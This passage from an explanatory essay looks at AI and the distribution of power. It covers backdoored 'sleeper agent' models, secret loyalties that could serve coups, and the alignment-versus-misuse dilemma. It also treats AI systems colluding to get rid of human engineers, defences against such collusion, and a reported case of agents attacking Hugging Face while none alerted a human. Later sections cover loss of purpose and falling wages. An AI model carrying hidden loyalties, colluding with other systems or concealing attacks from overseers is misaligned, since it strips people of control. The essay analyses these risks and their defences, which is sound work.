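There is already some evidence that developers can hide behaviour in this way. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. A secret loyalty would be harder to build, because it would have to work in situations its developer couldn't foresee.

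AI can't replace an army today. But the plotters would need only enough force to seize power and enough help to keep it, not machines that could do everything people do or even govern well. Davidson and colleagues suggest defences such as auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

Nearly every human would have lost control after such a coup, even though "humanity" would have kept it, as with the world dictator in Bales's account.

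### The danger of obedient machines

If some people want power over others, making AI more obedient could make matters worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, present this as a dilemma, assuming that AGI would be able to dominate humanity. If it is misaligned, it may take over. If it is aligned with its operators, the operators will have more power than anybody has ever had and could take control of everyone else, openly or covertly. They could do so only because the system was aligned, since they could not rely on a system that ignored their instructions.

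Let a be the chance that AGI is aligned with its operators, t the chance of a catastrophic takeover if it is not, and m the chance of catastrophic misuse if it is. Someone who isn't an operator then faces this risk:

(1 − a)t + am

Operators who would misuse AGI need to fear only a takeover, so their risk is (1 − a)t. Suppose t is 40% and m is 20%. If alignment research raises a from 50% to 90%, the operators' risk falls from 20% to 4%, and everybody else's falls half as far, from 30% to 22%. If m is 50% instead, the operators' risk falls by the same amount, but everybody else's rises from 45% to 49%. These numbers are invented, and they treat the two catastrophes as equally bad, although a tyrant would probably let some people live. But the example shows why people who expect to control AGI may be keener on alignment than people who don't.

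Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment could in principle reduce the risk from misaligned AI without increasing the risk of misuse, although many current techniques probably do make misuse easier. An AI system that refused to help anybody seize power, including its owner, would reduce both risks. But its owner might not want such a system, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung particularly emphasize good governance.

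Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that giving AGI to many people may not solve the problem, because any one of them could try to subjugate the rest. If a hundred people each had a 1% chance of trying, and decided independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one tried. This part of their argument is weaker because it no longer fits their assumption that an AGI could dominate everyone. If a hundred people each have one, no single AGI can dominate the other ninety-nine just by existing, and an attempted coup might fail. Amodei similarly expects AI to be among the best defences against other people's AI.

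The AI industry is split over how widely to share its models. Willison (2026) describes an open letter from the summer of 2026 in defence of models that anyone can download and modify. Anthropic did not sign it. Amodei replied by warning about cyberattacks, biological weapons and authoritarian governments, though Anthropic also said it had never advocated a ban on such models. Both sides can point to a real danger. Keeping models in a few hands gives each owner more power, while sharing them widely makes it more likely that someone will use one to do something terrible. Which danger is greater depends mostly on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and the answer may be different for computer viruses than for biological ones.

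### Who is paying already?

Other critics think that talk of humanity's future hides what is happening to particular people now. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that companies use the language of safety and of "benefiting humanity" to avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They would rather researchers built systems for well-defined tasks, which engineers know how to test.

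Gebru had objected to the 2023 letter within days of its release. The letter's first footnote cites a paper she had written with Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. In a joint reply, Gebru, Bender and other co-authors complained that the letter's supporters were worrying about imaginary powerful minds, when the harms were already real and came from decisions by people and companies.

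Similar examples are easy to find. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could make its models less toxic. OpenAI says its mission is to benefit all of humanity, which includes those workers, but the company clearly did not benefit everyone equally.

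The communications scholar Dave Karpf makes a related complaint about Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help whoever is ahead, even if Amodei's concern is sincere. Karpf would take essays like Amodei's just seriously enough to stop trusting the people who write them with so much power.

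How much of this criticism holds? The history of the movements is its weakest part, because a fear can have disreputable ancestors and still be justified. Turing had never heard of longtermism. The complaint about vague language is stronger, but it fits some appeals much better than others. The Center for AI Safety statement names no victim smaller than the human species and no one whose job it is to act. The 2023 letter, by contrast, asks for laws to make companies liable for harm, mentions jobs, and says that such decisions must not go to "unelected tech leaders". (One of its signatories, Elon Musk, announced an AI company of his own four months later.)

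People can worry about extinction without ignoring present harm. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, lists misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and asks governments to "also" deal with extinction. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain to test whether one concern crowds out the other. Reading about existential risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about readers, but it doesn't settle whether politicians and funders, who have limited time and money, neglect one problem when they take up the other.

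### Would a disaster unite everyone?

The best reply to the critics is that extinction would kill the shareholders along with the Kenyan workers. Violent conquest by machines would probably spare very few people, so everybody has a reason to prevent both. This reply is right as far as it goes. Bannon and Prince Harry can sign the same statement without sharing any other political aim.

But people who would suffer equally from a disaster can disagree about how much risk of it to accept. Suppose that AI has a chance p of killing everyone and will otherwise bring somebody a gain of G, and that she counts her death as a loss of L. If she considers only herself, the gamble looks worthwhile to her when:

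(1 − p)G > pL

With p at 5% and L at 100, she will accept if her gain is more than about 5.3. An AI company founder who expects a gain of 50 will accept, while a farmer who expects a gain of 2 will refuse. People can also have reasons other than greed to accept. Someone with an incurable illness has much to gain from faster medical progress and perhaps not long to live without it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease just a few years before there was a cure.

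If p is 90%, though, the gain has to be above 900, and both the founder and the farmer should refuse. How far people's interests coincide therefore depends on how likely the disaster is. If MIRI's leaders are right about the odds, nearly everyone should be on the same side. If the chance is a few per cent, the interests of those who would collect most of the benefits conflict with the interests of those who would mainly share the danger, even though both groups can honestly say they want humanity to survive.

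People can also be wrong about their own interests. Aguirre thinks that companies and countries race because each expects to control AGI and considers itself the best steward of that power. He argues that this is a mistake because AGI would absorb power rather than grant it. If he is right, they are acting against their own interests and better information might stop them, but if they could control AGI, better information might make them race harder.

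Even extinction or takeover, the outcomes most likely to unite people, wouldn't unite everyone, because a few people don't want to be on humanity's side in this sense. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and should not resist it. Whether that would be a loss is a question about values.

### Would AI systems be the other side?

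Aguirre calls superhuman AI a "second species" and says that if the race goes on, the winner will be "AI itself". But members of a species don't necessarily work together. Wolves kill wolves from other packs, and most people who have died in wars were killed by other people. To act as one side, AI systems would need reasons to cooperate with each other against people, and a way to do it.

Copies of the same model have the best chance of cooperating. They have the same abilities and tendencies, so each can guess fairly well what the others will do. But identical agents need not have compatible aims. Copies that all want the world to contain more paperclips can work together, while copies that each want the highest score for themselves have reason to fight. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, nearly all of which ran on one model, cooperated even when this could hurt their own scores,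 so copies can work together in practice. It is much less clear that they would cooperate with agents that aren't copies of them.

Models from different developers could cooperate if each could trust the other to keep a bargain. People use contracts and courts for this. In theory, computer programs could instead read each other's code. A program in a prisoner's dilemma might follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise don't". Two copies of it will cooperate, and neither can gain by changing its rule, since the other would see the change. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that sufficiently advanced AI systems could reason about each other's code, and that people would then be unable to play them off against each other. Today's models can't cooperate this way, because nobody can yet read the intentions of a large neural network from its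 billions of numbers. Much more capable models might be able to, or might find a similar method.

AI systems with different goals could still share an interest in weakening human control. One might want to make paperclips and another to prove theorems, but human engineers could switch off both. Both systems would therefore benefit from working together to get rid of the engineers, though their interests would conflict once they had to divide up the factories.

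The engineer Eric Drexler, also writing in 2022, thought that people could prevent such collusion by using many different systems, restricting communication between them, and assigning some to find faults in others' work. A conspiracy is fragile when any member can betray it. If a thousand systems each had a 99.9% chance of keeping the secret, and decided independently, the chance that all of them would keep it is about 37%. People could lower this further by rewarding informers.

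This depends on the systems acting independently. If all thousand are copies of one model in similar situations, they may all inform or all stay silent, and the chance of silence could be almost as high as for a single system. METR found no agent that alerted a human to the July attack. Drexler's plan therefore needs systems that differ from one another, but companies have commercial reasons to run huge numbers of copies of whichever model is best. Models from different companies may also differ less than they appear to, since companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods.

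Systems with different owners have more dividing them. A system that manages one company's investments succeeds by beating rival companies' systems, and an army's system would have to fight other armies' systems. As long as these systems do what their owners want, each side will include both people and machines. One OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" looks forward to a "Multipolar galaxy" with a "pantheon" of superintelligences living alongside people. Altman and Brockman also count on competition to prevent "a concentration of power".

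Rivalry between machines would not guarantee that people did well, though. Hernán Cortés had only hundreds of Spanish soldiers when he first marched on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and the Spaniards were divided. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a force to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited most of its men. The people of Mexico were divided too. Tens of thousands of indigenous allies, including the Tlaxcalans, who were old enemies of the Aztecs, fought beside the Spaniards in the siege of 1521.

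Someone who had predicted a war between "the Spaniards" and "the Mexicans" would have been wrong about the sides but roughly right about who would end up in charge. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to ally with the Spaniards, and the Spanish crown rewarded them with privileges that most of their neighbours never got, but they still became its subjects.

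## What would people lose if obedient machines surpassed them?

Unlike the Tlaxcalans, the people in Turing's first radio talk stay in charge, but they still feel humbled because the machines think better than they do. If everybody also keeps their income and political influence, the things they could still lose are rank in ability, esteem for being good at things, and purpose, which here means having something to do that seems worth the effort.

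People would, by definition, lose their rank. Whether they also lost esteem and purpose would depend on how they reacted and what they had valued before.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that speakers on the subject usually offer "a grain of comfort" by claiming that no machine could ever imitate some particularly human characteristic. His examples included smoking a pipe and writing good English, which machines have since learned to do. He refused to offer any such comfort because he believed that there were no such limits.

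### How people react in experiments

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people a video of robots that were presented as either autonomous or not. They asked separately about realistic threats (to jobs, safety and resources) and identity threats (to the idea that humans are unique). People who thought the robots were autonomous saw more of both. Because the two rose together, we can't tell from this result whether plainly safe machines would still threaten anyone's identity.

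A 2016 experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues is closer to Turing's case because it varied what people heard about the robots' ability. Participants watched either a very humanlike robot or a more mechanical one. The humanlike robot seemed more threatening, but only to participants who had heard that such robots could outperform people at physical and mental tasks. People may therefore mind being outperformed by a machine more when it resembles them.

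In *The AI Effect* (2023), Santoro and Monin tested something very like Turing's grain of comfort. They first divided human traits into those people thought AI shared, such as using logic or language, and those people thought distinctively human, such as having a personality. According to Stanford GSB, about 800 people in the main test read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 traits was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential. The effect is probably real, since the project included five studies and 5,111 participants, but it may fade once people forget the article.

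Caring less about the things others do better is a good way to protect your self-esteem. If your neighbour starts beating you at tennis, you can decide that tennis matters less than friendship, but this works less well if he is also a better friend than you.

PsyPost describes experiments in which Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill tested how people respond to a machine that seems to have distinctively human traits. Some participants watched a robot dance and others watched one do parkour. Those who saw the dancing robot thought it had more of a mind, and they were more willing to support harsh treatment of workers, such as invasive tracking. In a second experiment, with 451 people, seeing the dancing robot made participants regard other people as less human, but only if its abilities were roughly human. When the researchers said it had infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision, PsyPost reports, the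 effect reversed and participants saw other people as more human.

X-ray vision is weak evidence for the comforting idea that vastly superior machines will make us value each other more, because it is a strange ability rather than a better version of one that people have. A machine that consoled the bereaved better than their friends could would be a harder test of that idea.

People also give machines less credit for the same work. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 1,708 participants liked an artwork less when its label said that AI had made it. They also thought it less creative and felt less awe, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues interpret this as a defence of a shaken belief in human uniqueness. That may be part of the explanation, but the label also tells people something true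 about where the work came from. People can like a work less for that reason without being biased, as a mother would if she learned that a printer had produced the drawing on her fridge.

### Nearly thirty years of losing at chess

These experiments mostly measure attitudes within minutes of people reading an article or watching a video. Chess players have had much longer to get used to being outclassed by machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, according to ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026). In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, Kasparov (2026) calls himself the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose his job to a machine, but he remained the world's top-rated player until he retired in 2005.

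Chess has flourished since. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, though many of those accounts must be idle. Tournament organisers ban computer help, and crowds follow matches between people who would both lose to a chess program on a phone. *Weekend Diversion* (esiegel, 2013) quotes another former world champion, Viswanathan Anand, as saying "I no longer have any issues", which suggests that he once did. He compared the question to asking an astronomer whether he minds that the telescope does all the work.

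Go players have had a more mixed experience. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even the top human player would now face an entity nobody could defeat. But when Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, they found that players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Shin's team used such a program to judge the moves, and players also train with them, so some of the improvement is imitation. But players also came up with more new moves. Professionals fell behind machines while their own play improved, so their loss was relative rather than absolute.

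The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people compare themselves mainly with others of similar ability. A runner may brood over losing to a clubmate, but not over losing to a motorbike. If Festinger was right, being surpassed by a machine hurts most while its ability is still close to ours and hurts less as its lead grows, which fits Anand's case better than Lee's.

### Mathematicians in the autumn of 2026

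Mathematicians have had months rather than decades to adjust. In July, Terence Tao told their largest international congress that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" and that they would have to ask why they did mathematics at all (Howlett, 2026, *The summer AI ate math*).

Three graduate students at MIT put that question to their peers, among others. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* in October 2026, with answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. The percentages below are in Romero (2026), *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*:

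| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of staying in academic mathematics | about 70% less likely | 9% more likely |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less motivated | 10% more motivated |
| Prospects of a tenured job | 76% harder to get | 7% easier to get |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) also reports that 81% had considered changing their plans, though only 8% had decided to. It includes the researchers' warning that respondents volunteered and may not be typical. If people whose prospects had worsened were three times as likely to take part as everyone else, the 70% in the first row would correspond to about 44% of the whole group, which is still a large share.

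Much of this is about jobs. Someone who expects no job afterwards has less reason to spend six years on a thesis, however much she loves the subject. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) worries about the students and untenured researchers whose careers the new tools are disrupting. If everything could freeze at that moment, Baker would be "thrilled" by the tools, because they help with understanding ideas.

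The survey also found that 86 people, about a third of participants, would be "very unhappy" if AI solved a problem they were working on, while six would be "very happy". Even this unhappiness may be partly about jobs, since a young mathematician loses a publication if AI gets the result first.

Better evidence of a loss of purpose comes from people who have already succeeded. Hugo Duminil-Copin won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2022. After OpenAI released its October results, he cried so hard that he woke his daughter, and said, "They have annihilated my field of research." *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) also quotes Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, who feels "enormous grief" but is exhilarated on some days. Other mathematicians were more hopeful, at least before the October results. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility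 that AI might eclipse them*, published by Understanding AI, describes interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at the July congress, where the reporter was surprised that many were optimistic.

### Why a theorem isn't a game of chess

A computer's win at chess doesn't stop two people from playing a new game whose result nobody knows. Once a machine has proved a theorem, though, no person can ever be the first to prove it. New problems will keep turning up, and the German Mathematical Society insisted in November that mathematics is not a closed system like a board game. But this helps only if people solve some of the new problems before machines do.

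Chess also has referees. Mathematicians could agree to work without AI, and some already do, but nobody enforces the agreement. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) retells a story from the survey in which a research group shared a problem with a visitor, on the understanding that they would all use traditional methods. A few days later the visitor emailed them a complete AI-generated proof.

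Perhaps the point was always to understand, rather than to be first. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves. By that standard, people still have plenty to do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November runs to about 17 million lines of computer code, and mathematicians have only begun to write a version that people can follow.

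The young mathematicians ranked deep understanding and beauty above solving problems as reasons for doing mathematics, which seems to agree with Thurston. But more than half said they would leave if the only work left was digesting proofs by AI. DeepTech reports several reasons. Some doubted that anyone would pay for such work, or expected AI to take it over as well. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain tops. You can walk across it safely, but if you have never touched the rock in the valley, you won't know why the bridge has to be there.

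The respondent is right that searching for a proof teaches things that reading it does not. But mathematicians have always learned most of what they know from other people's proofs, and people can understand calculus without rediscovering it. So if machines surpassed us, people who mainly wanted to discover things would lose more than those who wanted to understand them.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, give mathematics four functions: finding truths, providing tools, forming part of human culture, and developing human minds. Machines might manage the first two alone, but they can't take over the other two, any more than a robot can keep you fit by going to the gym in your place. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, goes further and says that mathematics is a human practice by definition. This definition gives universities a good reason to keep teaching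 mathematics, though it won't console Duminil-Copin.

### Worth that never depended on rank

Many people would say that Turing's humbled species has misjudged its own value. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that something of equal value can replace whatever has a price, but nothing can replace what has dignity. He based human dignity on the capacity to act on moral principles, which a slow thinker can have as fully as a genius. Machines with that capacity would also have dignity, but people would keep all of theirs, just as a new citizen doesn't make anyone else less of a citizen.

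Religious views of dignity depend even less on outperforming others. In Jewish and Christian teaching, people matter because God made them in his image. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, says that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements. Christians have also long accepted that people are not the most intelligent creatures. Thomas Aquinas taught in the thirteenth century that angels grasp at once what people have to work out step by step.

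On these views, people would keep their worth if machines surpassed them, but they could still lose esteem. Someone can be sure that God loves her and still be miserable when a machine finishes her life's work in an afternoon. Aquinas's angels surpassed humans in intellect, but they did not publish work that competed with human scholarship.

People who think that humans matter more than pigs because humans are more intelligent do have a belief at stake. They seem committed to saying that a more intelligent machine would matter more than they do. They could reply that intelligence counts only up to a threshold, and that everyone above it matters equally, but then they need a reason to put the threshold just below humans. Kant avoids this problem because he doesn't rank people by intelligence, though he has trouble explaining the dignity of babies, who can't yet act on principles.

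### Purpose when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do every practical task better than people can. People would lose their jobs and, more fundamentally, their practical reasons for much of what they do in their free time. They would not need to run to keep fit if a pill had the same effect, or practise the piano if a machine could give them the skill.

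Bostrom thinks a great deal would survive, including pleasure, rich experience and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. Purpose is harder to preserve, because many purposes come from problems that need solving. One of his answers is that people can give themselves artificial purposes, as a golfer does when she tries to get the ball into the hole with her clubs even though she could carry it there. Other people can also give you a purpose. For example, your oldest friend may want you to sing at her wedding, and a better singer couldn't do that for you.

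The philosopher Bernard Suits had a similar idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978), and saw what might go wrong with it. He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and argued that people in a utopia would have nothing else to do. At the end of the book, his hero has a vision in which many of them decide that a life of mere games isn't worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than the ones computers make and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again, and they finally ban the computers.

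The people in the vision deceive themselves because they want their work to be necessary. Many people don't need that. Climbers, for example, take the hard way up mountains that they know have a cable car. Bostrom is probably right that people like this would be fine. But most climbers also have families and colleagues who rely on them, so they are weak evidence that anyone could live entirely on artificial purposes.

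### Being needed

The Dalai Lama and the American writer Arthur Brooks argued in *The New York Times* in 2016 that everyone needs to be needed. Some evidence supports this. Tara Gruenewald and colleagues followed more than 1,000 Americans in their seventies for seven years and found that those who seldom felt useful to others were more likely to become disabled or die. The researchers allowed for differences in health at the start, but people often feel useless because they are already declining in ways a survey can miss. We therefore can't learn from this study how much harm the feeling does by itself.

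If being needed matters in itself, neither dignity nor leisure replaces it. A retired engineer who mends his neighbours' bicycles enjoys the work, but he also likes that they depend on him. If a machine did the job better and for free, he could still mend bicycles, but his neighbours would no longer need him to.

But being needed depends on somebody else having a need. No decent doctor would want a disease to continue so that patients kept needing her, and the neighbours are surely entitled to working bicycles. So although being needed is a real good, it is a weak reason to withhold help.

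It is also safest where people want a particular person rather than a service. A small boy wants his father to read to him, even if a machine does the voices better. The father would lose this only if the boy came to prefer the machine, which no theory of dignity can rule out.

### Who would bear the loss?

Most people have never been the best at anything, so being surpassed by machines as well would barely change their rank. Those who would lose rank are mainly the few at the top of each field and the people training to join them. This fits Gonçalves's reading of Turing, in which intellectuals had the most to fear. But almost anybody could lose the sense of being needed, including the man with the bicycles.

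Humanity would no longer be the most intelligent being on Earth, but a species has no feelings, so the loss would hurt only the people who take pride in that position, much as football supporters suffer when their country loses. They would probably recover. Sigmund Freud wrote in 1917 that Copernicus and Darwin had each wounded human self-love, by removing people from the centre of the universe and placing them among the animals. Hardly anyone now minds that the Earth is not at the centre. But Copernicus took away a belief without making anyone's work pointless, so his case is weaker evidence that people would recover from losing their purpose.

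Humanity as a whole could also lose knowledge. If enough students left mathematics, each perhaps for a good reason, fewer and fewer people would understand even the proofs that people had already found. People would then understand less mathematics than they do now, even if machines advanced the subject every year. They could ask the machines to explain, but somebody would have to know enough mathematics to follow the explanation.

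## Can people be better off while their share of power shrinks?

People could also fall behind machines in wealth and influence while growing richer. Suppose people's income rises from 100 to 300 while total income grows from 100 to 10,000, and the rest goes to AI systems or to companies that no person really controls. People now earn three times as much, but their share of total income has fallen from 100% to 3%.

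How much of something people can buy depends on whether anyone can make more of it. Suppose every buyer, human or machine, spends 90% of its income on goods that factories can make more of, such as bread and bicycles, and 10% on land. The price of bread and bicycles stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income of the whole economy | 100 | 10,000 |
| People's income | 100 | 300 |
| Bread, bicycles and so on that people buy | 90 | 270 |
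| Land that people can afford | all of it | 3% of it |

People get three times as much bread because bakers bake more when customers have more to spend. Nobody can bake more land, so its price rises a hundredfold, and people's share of total spending decides how much of it they get. If s is the fraction of income that every buyer spends on land, a standard formula for living standards multiplies people's by:

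3^(1 − s) × 0.03^s

If s is 10%, people are nearly twice as well off as before. If it is above about 24%, they are worse off, despite having three times the money.

The example also rests on an unstated assumption that people have already sold or lost most of their land. Buyers spend 1,000 a year on land altogether, so if people still owned all of it, the rent alone would be more than three times their income of 300.

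Political influence, like land, is partly limited in supply. A parliament can pass only one tax law at a time, so if lobbyists win by outspending each other, people who triple their spending will still lose to opponents who spend far more. Votes are different because each person gets one regardless of wealth, but this protects people only while elections decide who governs.

### What sets wages when machines can do every job

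Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if machines could do every kind of paid work. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, writes the amount of any kind of work that gets done as:

X = L + Q/α

Here L is human labour, Q is the computing power (compute) used in the work, and α is how much compute a machine needs to replace one unit of human labour. Restrepo assumes that α is finite for every kind of work, including physical work, which robots would do. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

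Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it or its value rises without limit. Restrepo suggests that producing energy and feeding people are examples. Other work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, is supplementary. People would miss it, but the economy could grow without more of it. Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it alongside them.

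From then on, a worker's wage equals the value of the compute she saves. If a machine needs 50 units of compute to do an accountant's daily work, and each unit could produce $4 of output elsewhere, the accountant earns $200 a day. If no machine does a potter's work, the potter earns less than it would cost to automate that work, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

Wages therefore stop growing with the economy. If H is the compute that it would take to replace everybody's work, and Q is now all the compute in the economy, labour's share of income can be at most:

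H / (Q + H)

With H at 100, the limit is 50% when Q is also 100, and 1% when Q reaches 9,900. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second. The highest estimate he uses for all human brains combined is about 10^28, so labour's share would be practically zero.

Total wages, however, never fall below what they were before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving a small group of workers into a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. If they could earn more there than outside, the economy would be wasting their labour, which Restrepo assumes competitive markets don't do. So they must already earn at least as much outside.

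The proof assumes that the zone can reproduce the old economy on a smaller scale without losing efficiency, that employers pay workers what their work adds, and that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo admits that the proof could fail on the last assumption, because a zone with farms would have to outbid the AI economy for land. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and rents together would not fall. "We own these other factors just as we own labor", he writes. But that "we" includes tenants, who can lose their wages without collecting any rent.

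The guarantee also covers only total pay, so an individual's pay can still drop suddenly when machines learn the last task that only people with her skill could do. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that Restrepo compares full automation with none, while workers today already benefit from some. They consider the gain to workers "much less assured", partly because wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. For example, the street knowledge a London taxi driver spent years memorising is worth less once anyone with a satnav can find the way.

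Other economists think labour would keep more than a tiny share of income. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that if machines can never do one essential physical task, labour keeps a constant share of income, such as 30% if physical work has a weight of 0.3 in production. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is people checking machines' work, so humans "will indeed be missed". Both papers reject Restrepo's premise that machines can do everything, rather than his reasoning from it. The claim about checking already looks doubtful, since METR's investigators needed AI to read the records of the July attack on Hugging Face.

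### How wages could fall

Matthew Barnett drops the assumption that compute and skill are the only scarce resources in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He starts with a common formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

A is the level of technology, L is labour (including machines that can replace workers), K is other capital such as factories and railways, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of n while land and technology stay fixed, wages are multiplied by n^(−c). If c is 0.1 and labour and capital grow a thousandfold, wages halve. Technology would have to become twice as productive to keep wages level.

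Barnett thinks technological progress might keep wages up for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years, and two in three within a century. These are guesses, and the formula can't be used to predict when technology will slow down.

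Wages might also rise for a long time before they fall. In one simulation in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), machines take over a constant fraction of tasks in every period and never run out of new ones to learn. Wages could keep growing if there were no fixed resource and enough tasks were left to people. With a fixed resource, however, capital builds up too slowly to keep pace with automation, and wages peak after about ten years. Workers could therefore infer little about the next decade from a decade of good pay rises.

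People who expect wages to hold up often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each specializes in what it gives up least to produce. The principle is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that wages will stay above any particular level. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 contracts or 10 songs, while a woman can write one contract or one song. The machine gives up ten contracts to write a song and she gives up only one, so she should write songs and trade them for contracts. But if the machine rents for $5 an hour, its songs cost 50 cents each. Nobody will pay her more than that for a song, so she can earn at most 50 cents an hour.

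Her pay is above zero because the machine has other things to do. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the similar idea that people might find it worth trading with ants because people's time is valuable. How much this helps depends on what machine time costs. In Restrepo's model, a unit of compute keeps its value however much compute there is. But if land is fixed, that value can keep falling until it no longer covers a person's food.

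The horses that tractors replaced probably kept a comparative advantage too, since there was always some job at which their disadvantage was smallest, but that work no longer covered the cost of their feed. Early in the twentieth century, about a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules. A zone without tractors, like Restrepo's zone without AI, would have needed that land to feed its horses, but farmers had more profitable uses for it.

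But a horse with forty acres of pasture and a court to enforce its title could have ignored the tractor.

### What the American figures show

American workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which their share is less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Another official measure of labor's share also reached a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026).

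Most of the fall in U.S. workers' share of national income came before AI could do much work, so it is not good evidence that the process Restrepo describes has started. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) puts the share at 66.2% in late 1960, mostly between 54% and 57% after 2010, and at 53.7% in early 2026. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001.

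The latest drop doesn't look unusual either. Economists at the New York Fed found that it resembled the falls after earlier recessions, and one of them told S&P Global (2026) that the share seemed to be falling "across all industries". If AI were the main cause, we would expect the share to fall more in programming than in plumbing. These totals can't rule out a small contribution from AI.

The decline is also slow. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that labour's share in the third quarter was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, a fall of less than one percentage point. At that rate, the share would take about 43 years to halve.

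Even a rapid fall in workers' share of income would not show that humanity's share was shrinking, because income that doesn't go to workers goes mostly to shareholders, landlords and lenders, who are also people. The figures so far measure how income is divided among people.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Barnett doesn't think low wages would make people poor. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that most people would become much richer because they would live on investments, rents and government payments. It estimates that if the American economy grew tenfold and tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult retiree more than $150,000 a year. All three write for Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have an interest in this conclusion.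 The arithmetic is still plausible, but it is harder to tell whether governments would pay.

Barnett has also complained, in a comment on Dung's paper, that "disempowerment" is too vague, because it can cover both a world in which people get less than 1% of income but live very well and much worse worlds. He compares people to eighteenth-century aristocrats. Industrialisation ended their dominance as a class, but many gained from it as individuals, and some became industrialists. In his view, people and AI systems with different goals could trade peacefully, and both could gain.

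Kulveit and colleagues accept the distinction Barnett wants, and apply it to more than income:

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
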